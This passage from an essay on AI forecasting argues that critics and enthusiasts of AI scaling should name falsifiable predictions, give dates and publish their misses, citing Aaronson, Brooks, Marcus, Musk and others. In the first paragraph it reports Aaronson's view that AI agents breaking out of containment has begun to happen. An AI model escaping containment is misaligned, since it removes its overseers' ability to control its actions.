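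They should also say in advance what result would change their minds. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics respond to each achievement by naming another that would make them reconsider. He recalls that twenty years ago, he and many colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both have begun to happen, and has changed his view as a result.

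Finally, critics should publish their misses as prominently as their successes. Brooks does so every year, and Litt conceded more than three years before his deadline. Remmelt, who bet on a market crash, wrote in a comment under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that he had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 1 in 8, and that he would still pay. Marcus candidly predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than his forecasts for 2025, but he gave no number to compare with the final score.

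Enthusiasts have the same obligations. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, after his similar forecast for 2025 had failed. Marcus complains that reporters rarely bring up Musk's record. Todd, by contrast, published the figures from his 2025 forecast that had turned out too low. If only critics publicly review their own forecasts, readers will see only the critics' mistakes. Conferences and magazines could ask everyone who makes a forecast, for or against scaling, to give a date and a way to check it.
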